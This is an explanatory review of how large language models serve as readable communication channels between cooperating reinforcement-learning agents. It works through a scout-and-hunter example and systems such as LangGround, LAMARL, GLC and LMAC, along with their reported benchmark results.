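# Large Language Models as Communication Layers in Reinforcement Learning Agents

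## What does it mean to put a language model between reinforcement learning agents?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes over many attempts to collect more of it. Such agents have become very good at narrow tasks such as Atari games and Go. When several agents share a task and each sees only part of the environment, they usually do better if they can send each other messages. In most of the early deep-learning work, those messages were numbers whose meaning had emerged during training, and neither people nor agents trained separately could read them.

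A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can therefore write and interpret ordinary sentences. Putting one between RL agents means using it in the communication layer, the part of the system that produces, carries or interprets the messages the agents act on. Researchers hope to keep the speed and skill of RL while making the messages readable.

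### Agents, policies and partial views

An RL agent works in steps. At step $t$ it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward $r_t$. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with the later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps its observations to its next action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training nudges those numbers in the direction (the gradient) that should increase the return. The agent receives only the score and is never told which action was right.

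The state is the full description of the environment at a given moment. Both players in a chess game see the state, but a robot in a building sees only one room at a time. This limited view is called partial observability. A robot that found a room empty a minute ago should not search it again, but it has to remember this, because its current camera image doesn't show that the room is empty. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) points out that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

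Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, a review of factory control, identify three differences between an LLM and an ordinary policy network that matter when the two are combined. An LLM works on text, while an ordinary policy takes a fixed list of numbers. The LLM's pretraining may let it cope with situations outside the training for the task. And one LLM call usually takes more time and computation than one step of a numeric policy. That delay is a large part of why many of the designs below leave moment-to-moment action to a small numeric network.

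### The cooperative problem with messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is RL with several agents in the same environment. Its cooperative form has a standard definition with an unlovely name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's version it consists of $n$ agents together with:

- a set $S$ of states, and a probability for each possible starting state;
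- a set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$, so that the team's joint action is $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$;
- a transition rule $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$;
- one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which the whole team shares;
- a set $O_i$ of observations for each agent, with a rule for how likely each observation is.

The problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward. Their separate observations make it hard to solve, since each agent needs a plan for every history it might encounter, and the number of possible plans is enormous.

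Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add one more ingredient, a set $M$ of possible messages. Each agent's policy then takes the form

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, m_i)$$

which reads: the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, given its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions and the messages $m_i$ that have reached it. An LLM in the communication layer changes what goes into $m_i$.

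In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), an agent chooses both an ordinary action and a message at each step. The message has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, which can increase the team's reward only by changing what a receiver does.

Most work on this problem uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use anything, including the true state, the other agents' policies, and a shared network that scores the team's joint action. After training, each agent acts only on its own history and the messages it receives. Amato says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea. He treats any information used in learning as centralised if the agents lack it when they act.

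Some methods of this type use no messages. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) distinguishes "learning to communicate" from "learning to coordinate", in which agents get used to each other's habits during training and then act without communicating. These habits help a lot, but they cannot convey a fact that only one agent has and that changes from one episode to the next.

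### A scout, a hunter and four rooms

Suppose a target sits in one of four rooms, each equally likely. A scout sees which room it is. A hunter, who sees nothing, must pick a room, and the pair earns 1 if the hunter picks correctly and 0 otherwise.

With no message, the hunter can only guess, and succeeds 1/4 of the time. If the scout can send one bit, a 0 or a 1, the hunter can respond in at most two ways, so it can be right for at most two rooms, and the best possible success rate is 1/2. For example, the scout might send 0 for rooms A and B and 1 for rooms C and D, with the hunter picking A on a 0 and C on a 1. With two bits there are four messages, one per room, and the pair can succeed every time. In general, $K$ distinct messages allow a success rate of $K/4$, up to a maximum of 1.

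Two bits are enough to distinguish four rooms, but they do not determine which message stands for which room. There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ one-to-one codes, and all of them earn the same reward if the hunter decodes them correctly. If the four messages are labelled "kitchen", "office", "hall" and "cellar", one code gives each word its English meaning. Another sends "cellar" when the target is in the kitchen and "kitchen" when it is in the hall. Both earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agents no reason to prefer English.

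This causes problems only when an agent works with a partner it didn't train with. If a scout from one trained pair is matched with a hunter from another, and each pair settled on its code at random, the codes agree completely in 1 case out of 24. In 9 cases out of 24, they disagree about every room and the new pair never succeeds. The average success rate over all the cases is 1/4, the same as if the hunter ignored the scout.

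Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, make the general point that shuffling the symbols and adapting the receiver to match leaves the payoff unchanged but makes differently shuffled partners incompatible. They also found a way to avoid this incompatibility without human language. If some messages take more effort to send than others, and some meanings come up more often, then one code is best for everybody, with the easiest message standing for the most common meaning. Two agents that have never met can understand each other immediately if both have learned that rule. A person listening in would still need to learn it, though, and agents can't learn it from the four-room game as it stands, because messages take no effort to send and no room is more common than another.

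To make the scout use English, a designer has to add something from outside the game, such as examples to copy, a fixed dictionary, or a partner that already speaks English. An LLM can supply any of these. Even a scout that starts with English may not keep it, because further training on reward can make it use words in ways that differ from ordinary English, a problem known as language drift.

The example also shows why it is hard for a code to get started. While the hunter ignores messages, every message earns 1/4 on average, so the scout cannot tell a good message from a bad one, and the hunter is right to ignore messages as long as the scout sends them at random. Foerster and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a useful message brings reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and training otherwise discourages the sender from repeating it.

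### How agents learned to talk in numbers

Their method for escaping the trap, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), uses centralised training. While the agents learn, a direct connection between their networks replaces the one-bit channel and carries a real number. When the receiver makes an error, the gradient flows back through the connection into the sender's network and shows whether the number should have been higher or lower. In the four-room game, the gradient from the hunter's mistake would directly correct the scout's message. Noise on the connection pushes the numbers towards two extremes, and after training the system converts each one to a 0 or a 1.

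Foerster and colleagues tried this on a riddle about prisoners. Each day one prisoner visits a room with a light switch, their only means of communication, and the group goes free if a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, every learning method tested found a perfect strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL with a single network shared among the agents did best, while agents with separate networks and no gradients between them did no better than agents with no channel. To find out what the switch meant in the three-prisoner game, the researchers had to sample 1,000 episodes and extract a decision tree from them. The tree showed that after the second day, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited.

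CommNet dropped the restriction to bits. In this system, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced, each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden states, the lists of numbers inside their networks:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

where $J$ is the number of agents and $h_{j'}$ is the hidden state of agent $j'$. One test drew five agents at random from a pool of 500 and asked each to pull a different one of five levers. After reinforcement learning the CommNet agents pulled distinct levers at 94% of the maximum, against 59% for agents that could not communicate. In a traffic simulation, where cars with a narrow field of view had to cross a junction without colliding, the best version failed in 1.6% of runs and its silent counterpart in 9.4%. These are large gains, and they came from messages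 that no human had designed.

Averaging all agents' messages assumes that the agents are on the same side, and it hides who contributed what. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, which gives each agent its own reward and a learned gate that decides at each step whether to send a message. Predators competing for a prey learned to stop transmitting once they had reached it, and a prey that could have broadcast its position learned to stay silent. The gate is trained only on reward, with no explicit measure of what the agents are uncertain about, which is why *When to Communicate* (2026) calls it a black box.

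It can be hard to tell what such messages mean. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives the example of two cars that cannot see each other and must cross the same junction. The cars might be sending their exact coordinates at every step, or only announcing when they enter and leave. A reader could tell which at a glance if the messages were in English, but not when each message is a list of 64 real numbers.

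One attempt at translation paired each message vector with the English phrase that would give a listener the most similar belief about the sender's situation. This worked well for naming colours, where a simulated human listener did slightly better with the translated messages than with human descriptions. In the driving game, most of the content was lost. The listener had to say which of two situations a message came from, and got 57% right with the translations, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages from real people. The agents got 85% right when reading the original messages.

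Other research, on emergent language, made agents send discrete symbols, which at least look more like words. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) explains that the symbols have no prescribed meaning at the start, and that the agents agree on one during training. This is how the four-room game works too, and it has the same weakness. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the failure of independently trained agents to understand each other among the problems that led researchers to language models. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) adds that emergent protocols are often brittle, and hard to debug or trust.

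### Where a language model can attach

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt group the combinations of LLMs and MARL by which part of the formal problem the LLM affects: the policy, the reward, the communication between agents, or a planning level above them. It helps to divide the communication category further by when the LLM is used. The example of the scout and the hunter can illustrate each arrangement in turn.

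**Example messages for training.** LLM agents first play the game in words, and the designer records what they say in each situation. The RL scout then learns both to earn reward and to send messages close to the recorded ones, which breaks the 24-way tie. LangGround (2024) takes a similar approach, and the trained agents can act without the LLM. The examples can also come from people. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to produce and interpret descriptions of their observations in a human-defined language.

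**A protocol designed in advance.** The LLM reads a description of the task and writes the rule for messages before the agents start learning. For the four rooms, it might write a few lines of code that turn the room number into two bits. In LMAC, a system by Bae and colleagues, the LLM writes a program that maps the agents' observations to messages, then revises it using data from the environment. The LLM is not used after that, so it doesn't delay the agents while they act. The messages may well be numbers, but a person can read the program that generates them.

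An LLM can serve as a speaker at run time, writing or interpreting messages while the agents act. It might, for example, send a hunter the message "The target is in the cellar." If the hunter has a numeric policy, another component must turn that sentence into numbers the policy can use. In other systems, an LLM also does the acting. Sun and colleagues describe one such system, FAMA, which lets agents talk in natural language and fine-tunes the LLM on the task as they go. A run-time speaker can mention things that no designer foresaw, but this arrangement is also the most exposed to the cost and delay of LLM calls. Its messages may also be readable but false, or fail to explain what the agent did.

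Some systems use an LLM both while the agents act and to train them. In MARLIN, another system in Bahrpeyma and Reichelt's review, robots negotiate plans through an LLM as they act, but the plans mainly help train a policy that takes over more control as training proceeds.

**A language model can act as a planner that commands a controller.** The slow model chooses a subtask in words, such as "search the cellar", and passes it down to a fast policy, which turns it into steps, turns and door-openings. Both can sit inside a single robot, so a system may have a language channel without having a team. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt cite L2M2, which puts an LLM planner above a MARL team and reportedly matched MARL-only systems with less than 20% of their training samples. In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026), adding language guidance to a hierarchical RL system raised the accuracy of its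 subgoals from roughly 60% to close to 90%. Some of these controllers learned from reward and others by imitating demonstrations, so results for one kind may not hold for the other.

Using an LLM to write rewards is different from these four, though surveys often list it alongside them. In Eureka, an LLM proposes reward functions as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the LLM improves on the best. This can save a lot of engineering, but it changes $R$ in the formal problem and not $m_i$, so no agent receives a message from the LLM. In the four-room game, an LLM could write a good reward, with a bonus for quick answers and a penalty for opening the wrong door, but the scout and the hunter could still settle on any of the 24 codes. The exception is a reward given to the scout for sounding like English, which requires a model or examples of English to score against.

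## Can agents trained by reward learn to speak ordinary language?

Reward alone gives the scout in the four-room game no reason to use English. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangGround, which is designed to give agents a reason by using examples that GPT-4 wrote while playing the same task.

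### From sentences to vectors and back

GPT-4 agents first play the task as a text game. A rule-based interface turns each agent's observation into an English description and turns the reply back into a legal move. Each reply must contain an action and a message to the team. The prompts explain the rules but give no advice on how to coordinate or what to put in the messages. Li and colleagues file every message under its accompanying observation and action, which produced between 1,893 and 2,550 entries per task.

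An embedding model then converts each message into a vector of 256 numbers. Such models map sentences with similar meanings to vectors that point in similar directions, so the vector for "moving down from (0, 3)" should be close to the one for "heading down from (0, 3)".

Only now do the RL agents start to learn. Their network follows IC3Net, with the same kind of gate, and a single layer turns the agent's hidden state into a message vector, also 256 numbers long. Each agent acts on the average of these vectors. Whenever an agent's observation and action match an entry on file, training compares its message $c$ with the embedding $c_{\text{ref}}$ of the filed sentence. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

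$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left[1 - \cos\left(c_t^i,\, c_{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, the sums run over time steps $t$ and agents $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the language counts. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

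Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the scout sends $(3, 4)$, and the embedding of "The target is in the cellar" is $(4, 3)$. Both have length 5, so

$$\cos = \frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

and the penalty is $1 - 0.96 = 0.04$. If the scout had sent $(-3, 4)$, the cosine would be 0 and the penalty 1. With $\lambda = 10$, the value Li and colleagues used on their harder task, that message would add 10 to the loss. Where there is no entry on file, the reference is a vector of zeros, which has no direction to pull towards, and reward alone shapes the message.

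To show a message to a person or a language model, the system finds the sentence in the file whose embedding has the highest cosine with the vector. Say the file also contains "The target is in the kitchen" at $(0, 5)$. Its cosine with $(3, 4)$ is $20/25 = 0.80$, which is less than 0.96, so the system prints the sentence about the cellar. When a partner sends a sentence, the embedding model converts it into a vector and passes it to the RL agents. The agents can therefore receive any sentence, but they can send only sentences that GPT-4 wrote while Li and colleagues were collecting examples.

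The cosine also does not depend on the length of the message vector. The message $(6, 8)$ gets the same penalty and the same translation as $(3, 4)$, although the other RL agents receive different numbers and could respond differently. There is no evidence that the agents exploited this, but the loss does not prevent them from using length to send information that a reader would never see.

### Grid hunts and bomb disposal

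The simpler test is Predator Prey. Three predators search a 5-by-5 grid for one stationary prey, and an episode ends when all three have reached it or after 20 steps. In one version each predator sees the neighbouring cells (vision 1). In the other it sees the prey only when standing on it (vision 0), which makes messages much more valuable.

In Urban Search and Rescue, a more demanding task, three specialists have 100 steps to defuse five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb needs wire cutters of the right colours in the right order, but each specialist carries only two of the three colours and sees only the room it is in. The agents therefore have reason to send requests and plans as well as reports of what they see.

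Teams of LangGround agents trained together did about as well on Predator Prey as the best systems with unreadable messages, and they finished the rescue task in fewer steps than any of those systems. Making the messages readable did not hurt the team's performance. However, if $\lambda$ was too high, the agents failed to improve at the task, and if it was too low, their messages did not line up with English.

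Li and colleagues suggest that the language term doesn't hurt the agents' performance because it also encourages them to imitate GPT-4's behaviour in examples of competent play. This is plausible, and it means that better communication can't account for all of the faster learning.

The messages were close to GPT-4's in the same situations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on all the tasks. On BLEU, which scores the overlap of words and phrases from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.42 and 0.52. Nearby positions on the grid also tended to produce similar vectors. The correlation was 0.67 for LangGround and 0.54 for IC3Net, which was trained without language, so some of this similarity evidently comes from the task alone.

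### With a partner they have never met

The main reason to want agents to communicate in English is ad-hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with a partner they did not train with. Li and colleagues put two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent and counted the steps the team took to finish. For comparison, they used agents that send no messages and aeComm agents, which learn messages from which their observations can be reconstructed but which have no link to human language. The figures below are means with standard deviations, and lower is better.

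| Team of three | Predator Prey, vision 1 | Predator Prey, vision 0 | Urban Search and Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| Three language models | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| Two LangGround agents, one language model | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Two aeComm agents, one language model | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
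| Two silent agents, one language model | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

On Predator Prey, mixed teams with grounded messages were about two steps faster than those with the ungrounded code. On the rescue task, they were about three steps slower. Each condition had 24 episodes, eight for each of three random seeds. If those episodes are treated as independent, the three gaps are roughly 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0 standard errors, and chance often produces gaps of that size.

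The comparison with silent agents is more convincing, at least for vision 0 and the rescue task. With vision 0, the silent teams averaged exactly 20 steps with no spread, so all their episodes reached the 20-step limit without success. That limit also makes the other averages in the column hard to interpret, because a failed search counts as 20 steps no matter how long it would have taken.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal on the rescue task to its difficulty, which they say made reward shape the messages more strongly and left them less intelligible to outsiders. But the messages' cosine similarity to GPT-4's sentences was 0.79, only slightly lower than on Predator Prey. How well the language model understood the messages may also have made little difference to the result. Two of the three team members had trained together and could presumably still read each other's vectors, however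 well the third understood the translations. A team with one RL agent and two language models would be a stricter test of the translations.

The new teammate's language was also familiar to the agents, because the same version of GPT-4 played the teammate and wrote the examples they had copied. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people because of limited time and resources. A person would have phrased things differently and might have ignored or misread some messages.

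Researchers have tested trained agents with real people, but without letting them talk to each other. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports a study in which 30 people played alongside trained agents, ten of them alone with a machine and the rest in pairs. The researchers prohibited verbal communication, so the study shows how well people and agents can coordinate by watching each other, but not whether they would understand each other's messages.

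### What happens where there are no examples

A file of two thousand sentences can't cover every situation, so it matters what the agents send in the others. In one test, Li and colleagues removed four prey locations from training on the 5-by-5 grid and then put the prey there. The agents still completed the task. For three of the locations, the example translation named the correct cell. For prey at (1, 1), it was "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture", which would send a listener to the wrong place. The cosine similarity for that location was 0.81, the same as for (1, 3), where the example was right. A wrong coordinate barely changes the direction of a sentence's embedding, so messages can have a high average similarity and still give the wrong location.

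Li and colleagues ran a larger test on a 10-by-10 grid, varying the share of states with examples and measuring cosine similarity in the states without them. Similarity was 0.667 at 75% coverage, 0.304 at 50%, and 0.188 at 25%. They also report 0.775 for full coverage, which is best read as a ceiling because full coverage leaves no states without examples to measure. BLEU fell from 0.633 to 0.224 over the same range.

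They conclude that the agents have done more than memorise pairs of situations and sentences. That seems right at 75% coverage but doubtful at 25%. The large drop between 75% and 50% coverage is a concern for larger tasks, where a few thousand examples would cover a much smaller share of the possible situations than they do on a grid.

### Learning to describe and to understand

LangGround's agents imitate sentence embeddings and never produce or read words. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a more direct system, LAMARL, whose agents produce and read words one at a time.

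An agent learns to speak by practising captioning. It receives an observation with the correct description and predicts each word from the observation and the words before it. The penalty is the sum of $-\log p$ over the words, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to the correct word. If it gives "Prey" a probability of 0.9 and "North" 0.5, the penalty is $0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80$. A higher probability for "North" would lower the penalty.

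To learn to understand messages, the agent trains two encoders, one for the team's observations and one for its messages. Training raises the cosine similarity between an observation and its own description, and lowers it between an observation and descriptions of other situations. The agent trains on these objectives alongside the usual RL ones. LAMARL divides each loss by its most recent value, so that no loss dominates and no loss weight $\lambda$ has to be chosen by hand.

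A hand-written program, not a large language model, converts any observation into words, using a vocabulary of 6 to 11 words depending on the task. For the basic Predator Prey game, the entire vocabulary is Prey, North, South, East, West and Center. This is a very small part of English, but the program describes every state correctly, which avoids the coverage problem.

LAMARL finished ahead of every comparison system on all five tasks, with seven training runs per method. Its messages averaged 1.19 words. A reimplementation of LangGround, one of the comparison systems, beat the other learned codes on most tasks, but it did no better than agents that didn't communicate on a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour.

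In further tests, agents that learned the language but sent no messages still did better than silent agents that had not learned it. Part of the gain therefore comes from captioning improving an agent's internal picture of the environment, rather than from sending messages. Sending raw observations worked worse than sending words, even though the observations contain everything a sentence could convey and more, probably because the receivers had to work out for themselves which numbers mattered.

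To test ad-hoc teamwork, the researchers combined agents from separate training runs into teams of four. The teams ranged from four agents that had trained together to four that all came from different runs, and each mixture ran for 25,000 episodes. LAMARL had the highest success rate in every mixture, and its success rate fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. The reimplemented LangGround's success rate fell about as much as that of a code with no grounding.

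That result is awkward for LangGround, which is meant to help agents communicate with unfamiliar partners. The evidence is limited, because the reimplementation used 4 numbers per message instead of the original 256, which may be too few to preserve a sentence embedding's meaning. Still, it suggests that agents understand each other less reliably when their messages point in roughly the same direction as a sentence's embedding than when they use the same words.

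Bahrpeyma and Reichelt list better interaction between people and agents among LAMARL's reported benefits, but the experiment behind this claim had no human participants. The researchers put trained agents in an empty grid, inserted messages such as "Prey North" by hand, and recorded how the probability of each move changed. The agents generally became more likely to move in the announced direction. The effect was less clear for "Prey West", because these agents already tended to go left without a message. The experiment still shows that the words influence action, which LangGround's similarity scores cannot show.

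### Grounding in 32 bits

A LangGround message takes 256 numbers, or 8,192 bits at the usual precision, to convey something like "moving down from (0, 3)". Discrete symbols need far fewer bits, but in the standard coding each symbol is equally unlike every other, so knowing some of them does not help an agent guess the meaning of a new one. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) had already identified this drawback in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*. They borrowed the idea of word embeddings and gave the symbols positions in a learned space.

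*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties such symbols to a language model's sentences. Its system, GLC, compresses each observation into a 32-bit symbol and trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from it. Another network turns the symbol into a 256-number vector, and a cosine penalty like LangGround's pulls that vector towards the embedding of GPT-4's sentence.

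GLC also has a term that makes messages more alike when different agents send them within five steps of each other in the same episode. This term helped even though agents that see different parts of the map ought to have different things to report. On Predator Prey with vision 0, episodes took 9.13 steps with the full system and 11.26 without the term.

When the language term was removed instead, the agents took 10.87 steps, and cosine similarity to GPT-4's sentences fell from 0.87 to 0.06. The language term made the agents somewhat faster and accounted for nearly all of their readability. Du and colleagues also repeated the coverage test. Similarity was slightly higher this time but followed the same pattern, falling from 0.83 at full coverage to 0.25 when a quarter of the states had examples.

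In teams with one GPT-4 agent, GLC took 7.85 and 14.23 steps on the two versions of Predator Prey and 18.70 on the rescue task. It beat aeComm on all three, without LangGround's reversal. But its lead on the rescue task is only 1.6 steps, with standard deviations of 7 and 9, again over 24 episodes, so both the reversal and its absence here may be due to chance. The LangGround figures in this comparison match Li and colleagues' to within rounding, so they look like the original results carried over and should not count as a replication.

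With vision 1, GLC needed 144 bits per agent to finish an episode, compared with about 43,400 for LangGround and 130 for aeComm. The aeComm figure contradicts Du and colleagues' statement that GLC's total communication is substantially lower than that of all the methods they compared. GLC's advantages over aeComm are that its messages are readable and that it was faster in these tests. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten predators and four prey, GLC succeeded in 72% of episodes, aeComm in 58% and LangGround in 40%, so at that size LangGround's grounded code did worse than aeComm's, which has no grounding.

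### Small policies that only listen

If the speaker is a person, the agent may not need to speak, but it has to understand free-form sentences quickly, which is a reason not to run a large model while the agent acts. *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues) proposes using a small encoder instead. The short paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop contributions (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

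An LLM first writes many different phrasings of the messages a partner might send. A sentence-embedding model converts them to long vectors, and a second network learns to compress each vector to a few numbers from which the vector can be approximately rebuilt. The policy receives those numbers along with its ordinary observations and learns from reward as usual. Once trained, it can process a sentence without calling the LLM.

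In a lunar landing game, a partner warned the agent of danger zones it could not see. Two numbers per message were enough to raise the agent's average score from −7.40 without messages to −3.36 with them. In a driving game, the partner announced which side a merging car was coming from, and 32 numbers per message raised the score from 13.98 to 18.17. Both gains held for wordings not used in the policy's training. The gains are modest relative to the variation between episodes, at 0.47 and 0.31 standard deviations.

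Srikanth and colleagues compare receiving messages with receiving none, so their results don't show how much performance drops when the wording is unfamiliar, or whether a simple list of fixed commands would have worked as well. The partner was a program whose messages they assumed to be perfect, and they leave misleading messages and new danger zones to future work.

An encoder that reduces every sentence to two numbers can recognise a new way of saying "danger on the left". But it has no obvious way to represent a message about something else, such as a fuel leak, and would probably map it to a point among the warnings it has learned.

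### A language or a stock of sentences?

LangGround and GLC both show a reader the stored sentence nearest to an agent's message. With 1,893 stored entries, a reader can receive at most 1,893 different messages, or about 11 bits, and fewer if some entries repeat. The agents exchange 32 bits in GLC and up to 8,192 in LangGround. Teammates that trained together can respond to all of those bits, but a person sees only the nearest stored sentence.

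A stock of four sentences would be plenty for the four rooms, but the rescue task would need many more. In one message there, GPT-4 said which bomb it was inspecting and in which room, and then sent each of its two teammates to a room. With five bombs and five rooms, there are $5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 625$ possible messages of that form, a quarter of the whole file. A speaker that can combine words needs only the numbers from one to five and a sentence to put them in to produce all 625.

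LAMARL's agents can combine words from their tiny vocabulary. In every run the researchers examined, the agents' networks represented situations that call for "Prey South East" between those that call for "Prey South" and "Prey East". The reimplemented LangGround had no such arrangement. LAMARL's messages are therefore more like a language than LangGround's, though they can express very little.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herm, a system that builds messages by combining attributes with their values. Herm gives every attribute and every range of values its own long vector. It joins "health" to "0.40–0.50" with a multiplication-like operation, then adds the pairs together to describe everything the agent sees. An inverse operation recovers any pair from the total, and a program puts the pairs into template sentences, such as "I can not see Ally_0."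 Herm can therefore report combinations of facts that nobody has recorded beforehand. However, the agents don't choose what to communicate. A fixed procedure encodes each agent's observations and recent actions whether or not they matter, and Song and colleagues name letting agents choose as future work.

Song and colleagues also replaced one member of a trained StarCraft team with a language model that read these sentences. On one map, the full RL team scored 79.0. The team scored 68.4 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 31.6 with GLM-4.7. Making the vectors four times longer, which reduces decoding errors, raised those scores to 74.1 and 36.4. The choice of language model mattered far more than the precision of the messages. They did not report a run with the messages switched off, so it is unclear how much either model relied on them.

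## Can a language model design the messages in advance?

LangGround, GLC and LAMARL train agents to send something close to a sentence. LMAC's agents instead exchange short lists of numbers. An LLM decides which numbers are worth sending and writes the rule for messages before the agents start learning. Bae and colleagues put the LLM's work at under two minutes and about 23 cents per run.

### From a task description to a program

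The LLM, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, starts with a written description of the task, the full state and the agents' observations. The description explains each number in the observations, such as which two give an enemy's position relative to the observer. Bae and colleagues took this method from *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), in which an LLM writes code that adds task-related features to an RL agent's view of the state.

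The prompt then calls for a Python program that turns observations into messages. The messages should contain only what the other agents don't know and can't easily infer, and no part of the program may need training. The LLM must also explain in plain English how the messages are meant to help. If the program crashes, the LLM gets the error and tries again. This happened a little over twice per run on average.

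Bae and colleagues then test the messages before any agent has learned to use them. They use 5,000 episodes per task, recorded while agents without messages were learning to play, with the true state saved alongside each agent's observations. They train a decoder on these recordings, a network that tries to reconstruct the full state from one agent's history and the message the program would have sent that agent. They compare the result with a reconstruction made without the message.

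A summary of the scores goes into a new prompt. The LLM writes a short critique of its program, suggests what information is missing, and produces a new version. It does this twice, first to make the reconstruction more accurate and then to make it equally accurate for every agent. Further revisions added little. The final message joins the outputs of all three versions.

### Scoring a message before anyone uses it

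Let $s_{d,t}$ be item $d$ of the true state at time $t$, and $\hat{s}^{\,i}_{d,t}$ the decoder's estimate of it from what agent $i$ has seen and received. The estimate passes if its squared error is no larger than a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\chi^i_{d,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\hat{s}^{\,i}_{d,t} - s_{d,t})^2 \le \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recovery rate is the average of $\chi$ over time for one agent and one item. The knowledge imbalance is the variance of $\chi$ across agents. If a share $p$ of the agents recover an item at a given moment, that variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half of them recover it and 0.09 when 90% do. The variance is 0 both when every agent recovers the item and when none does, which is a good reason to work on accuracy first.

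In the four-room game, the state is just the room with the target in it. Without a message, the decoder can only guess, and the hunter's recovery rate is 1/4. The decoder can learn any of the 24 codes, which raises the rate to 1. A good message therefore gets credit even if no hunter has learned to respond to it, which removes the problem of getting a code started. But because every code reaches the same rate, English still scores no higher than a scrambled code.

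The scores are detailed enough to show which information a message conveys poorly. In a sample from one StarCraft task, messages raised one agent's recovery rate for a scout's vertical coordinate from 0.38 to 0.98, but raised the rate for the horizontal coordinate only from 0.52 to 0.64.

The test is fairly lenient. Bae and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 on most of the StarCraft maps they used. According to the prompt, state values run from 0 to 1, so an estimated coordinate passes if it is within $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ of the true value. This allows an error of more than a fifth of the distance across the map.

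### An Overseer, ten Banelings and a Roach

One of those maps resembles the game of the scout and the hunter, but with ten hunters. An Overseer, a flying scout, starts beside an enemy Roach at a random spot on a map full of cliffs. Ten Banelings, which attack by blowing themselves up, start elsewhere and have to converge on the Roach.

In GPT-4.1's first program, the Overseer sent 14 numbers. Two were the Roach's offset from the Overseer, one indicated whether the Roach was visible, and the other 11 identified the sender. The Overseer was the only sender, so those 11 numbers never changed and gave the Banelings no information, even though the prompt included an instruction to minimize redundancy.

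The bigger problem was that an offset from the Overseer is not much use to a Baneling that doesn't know where the Overseer is. The Baneling needs the Roach's offset from itself:

$$\text{Roach} - \text{Baneling} = (\text{Roach} - \text{Overseer}) + (\text{Overseer} - \text{Baneling})$$

Suppose the Roach is at (7, 8), the Overseer at (10, 6) and a Baneling at (2, 8). The Overseer sends (−3, 2), the Roach's position relative to its own. The Baneling should go 5 to the right, which is (−3, 2) + (8, −2), but the message leaves out (8, −2), the Overseer's position relative to the Baneling. A Baneling that treated the message as a direction would go left, away from the Roach.

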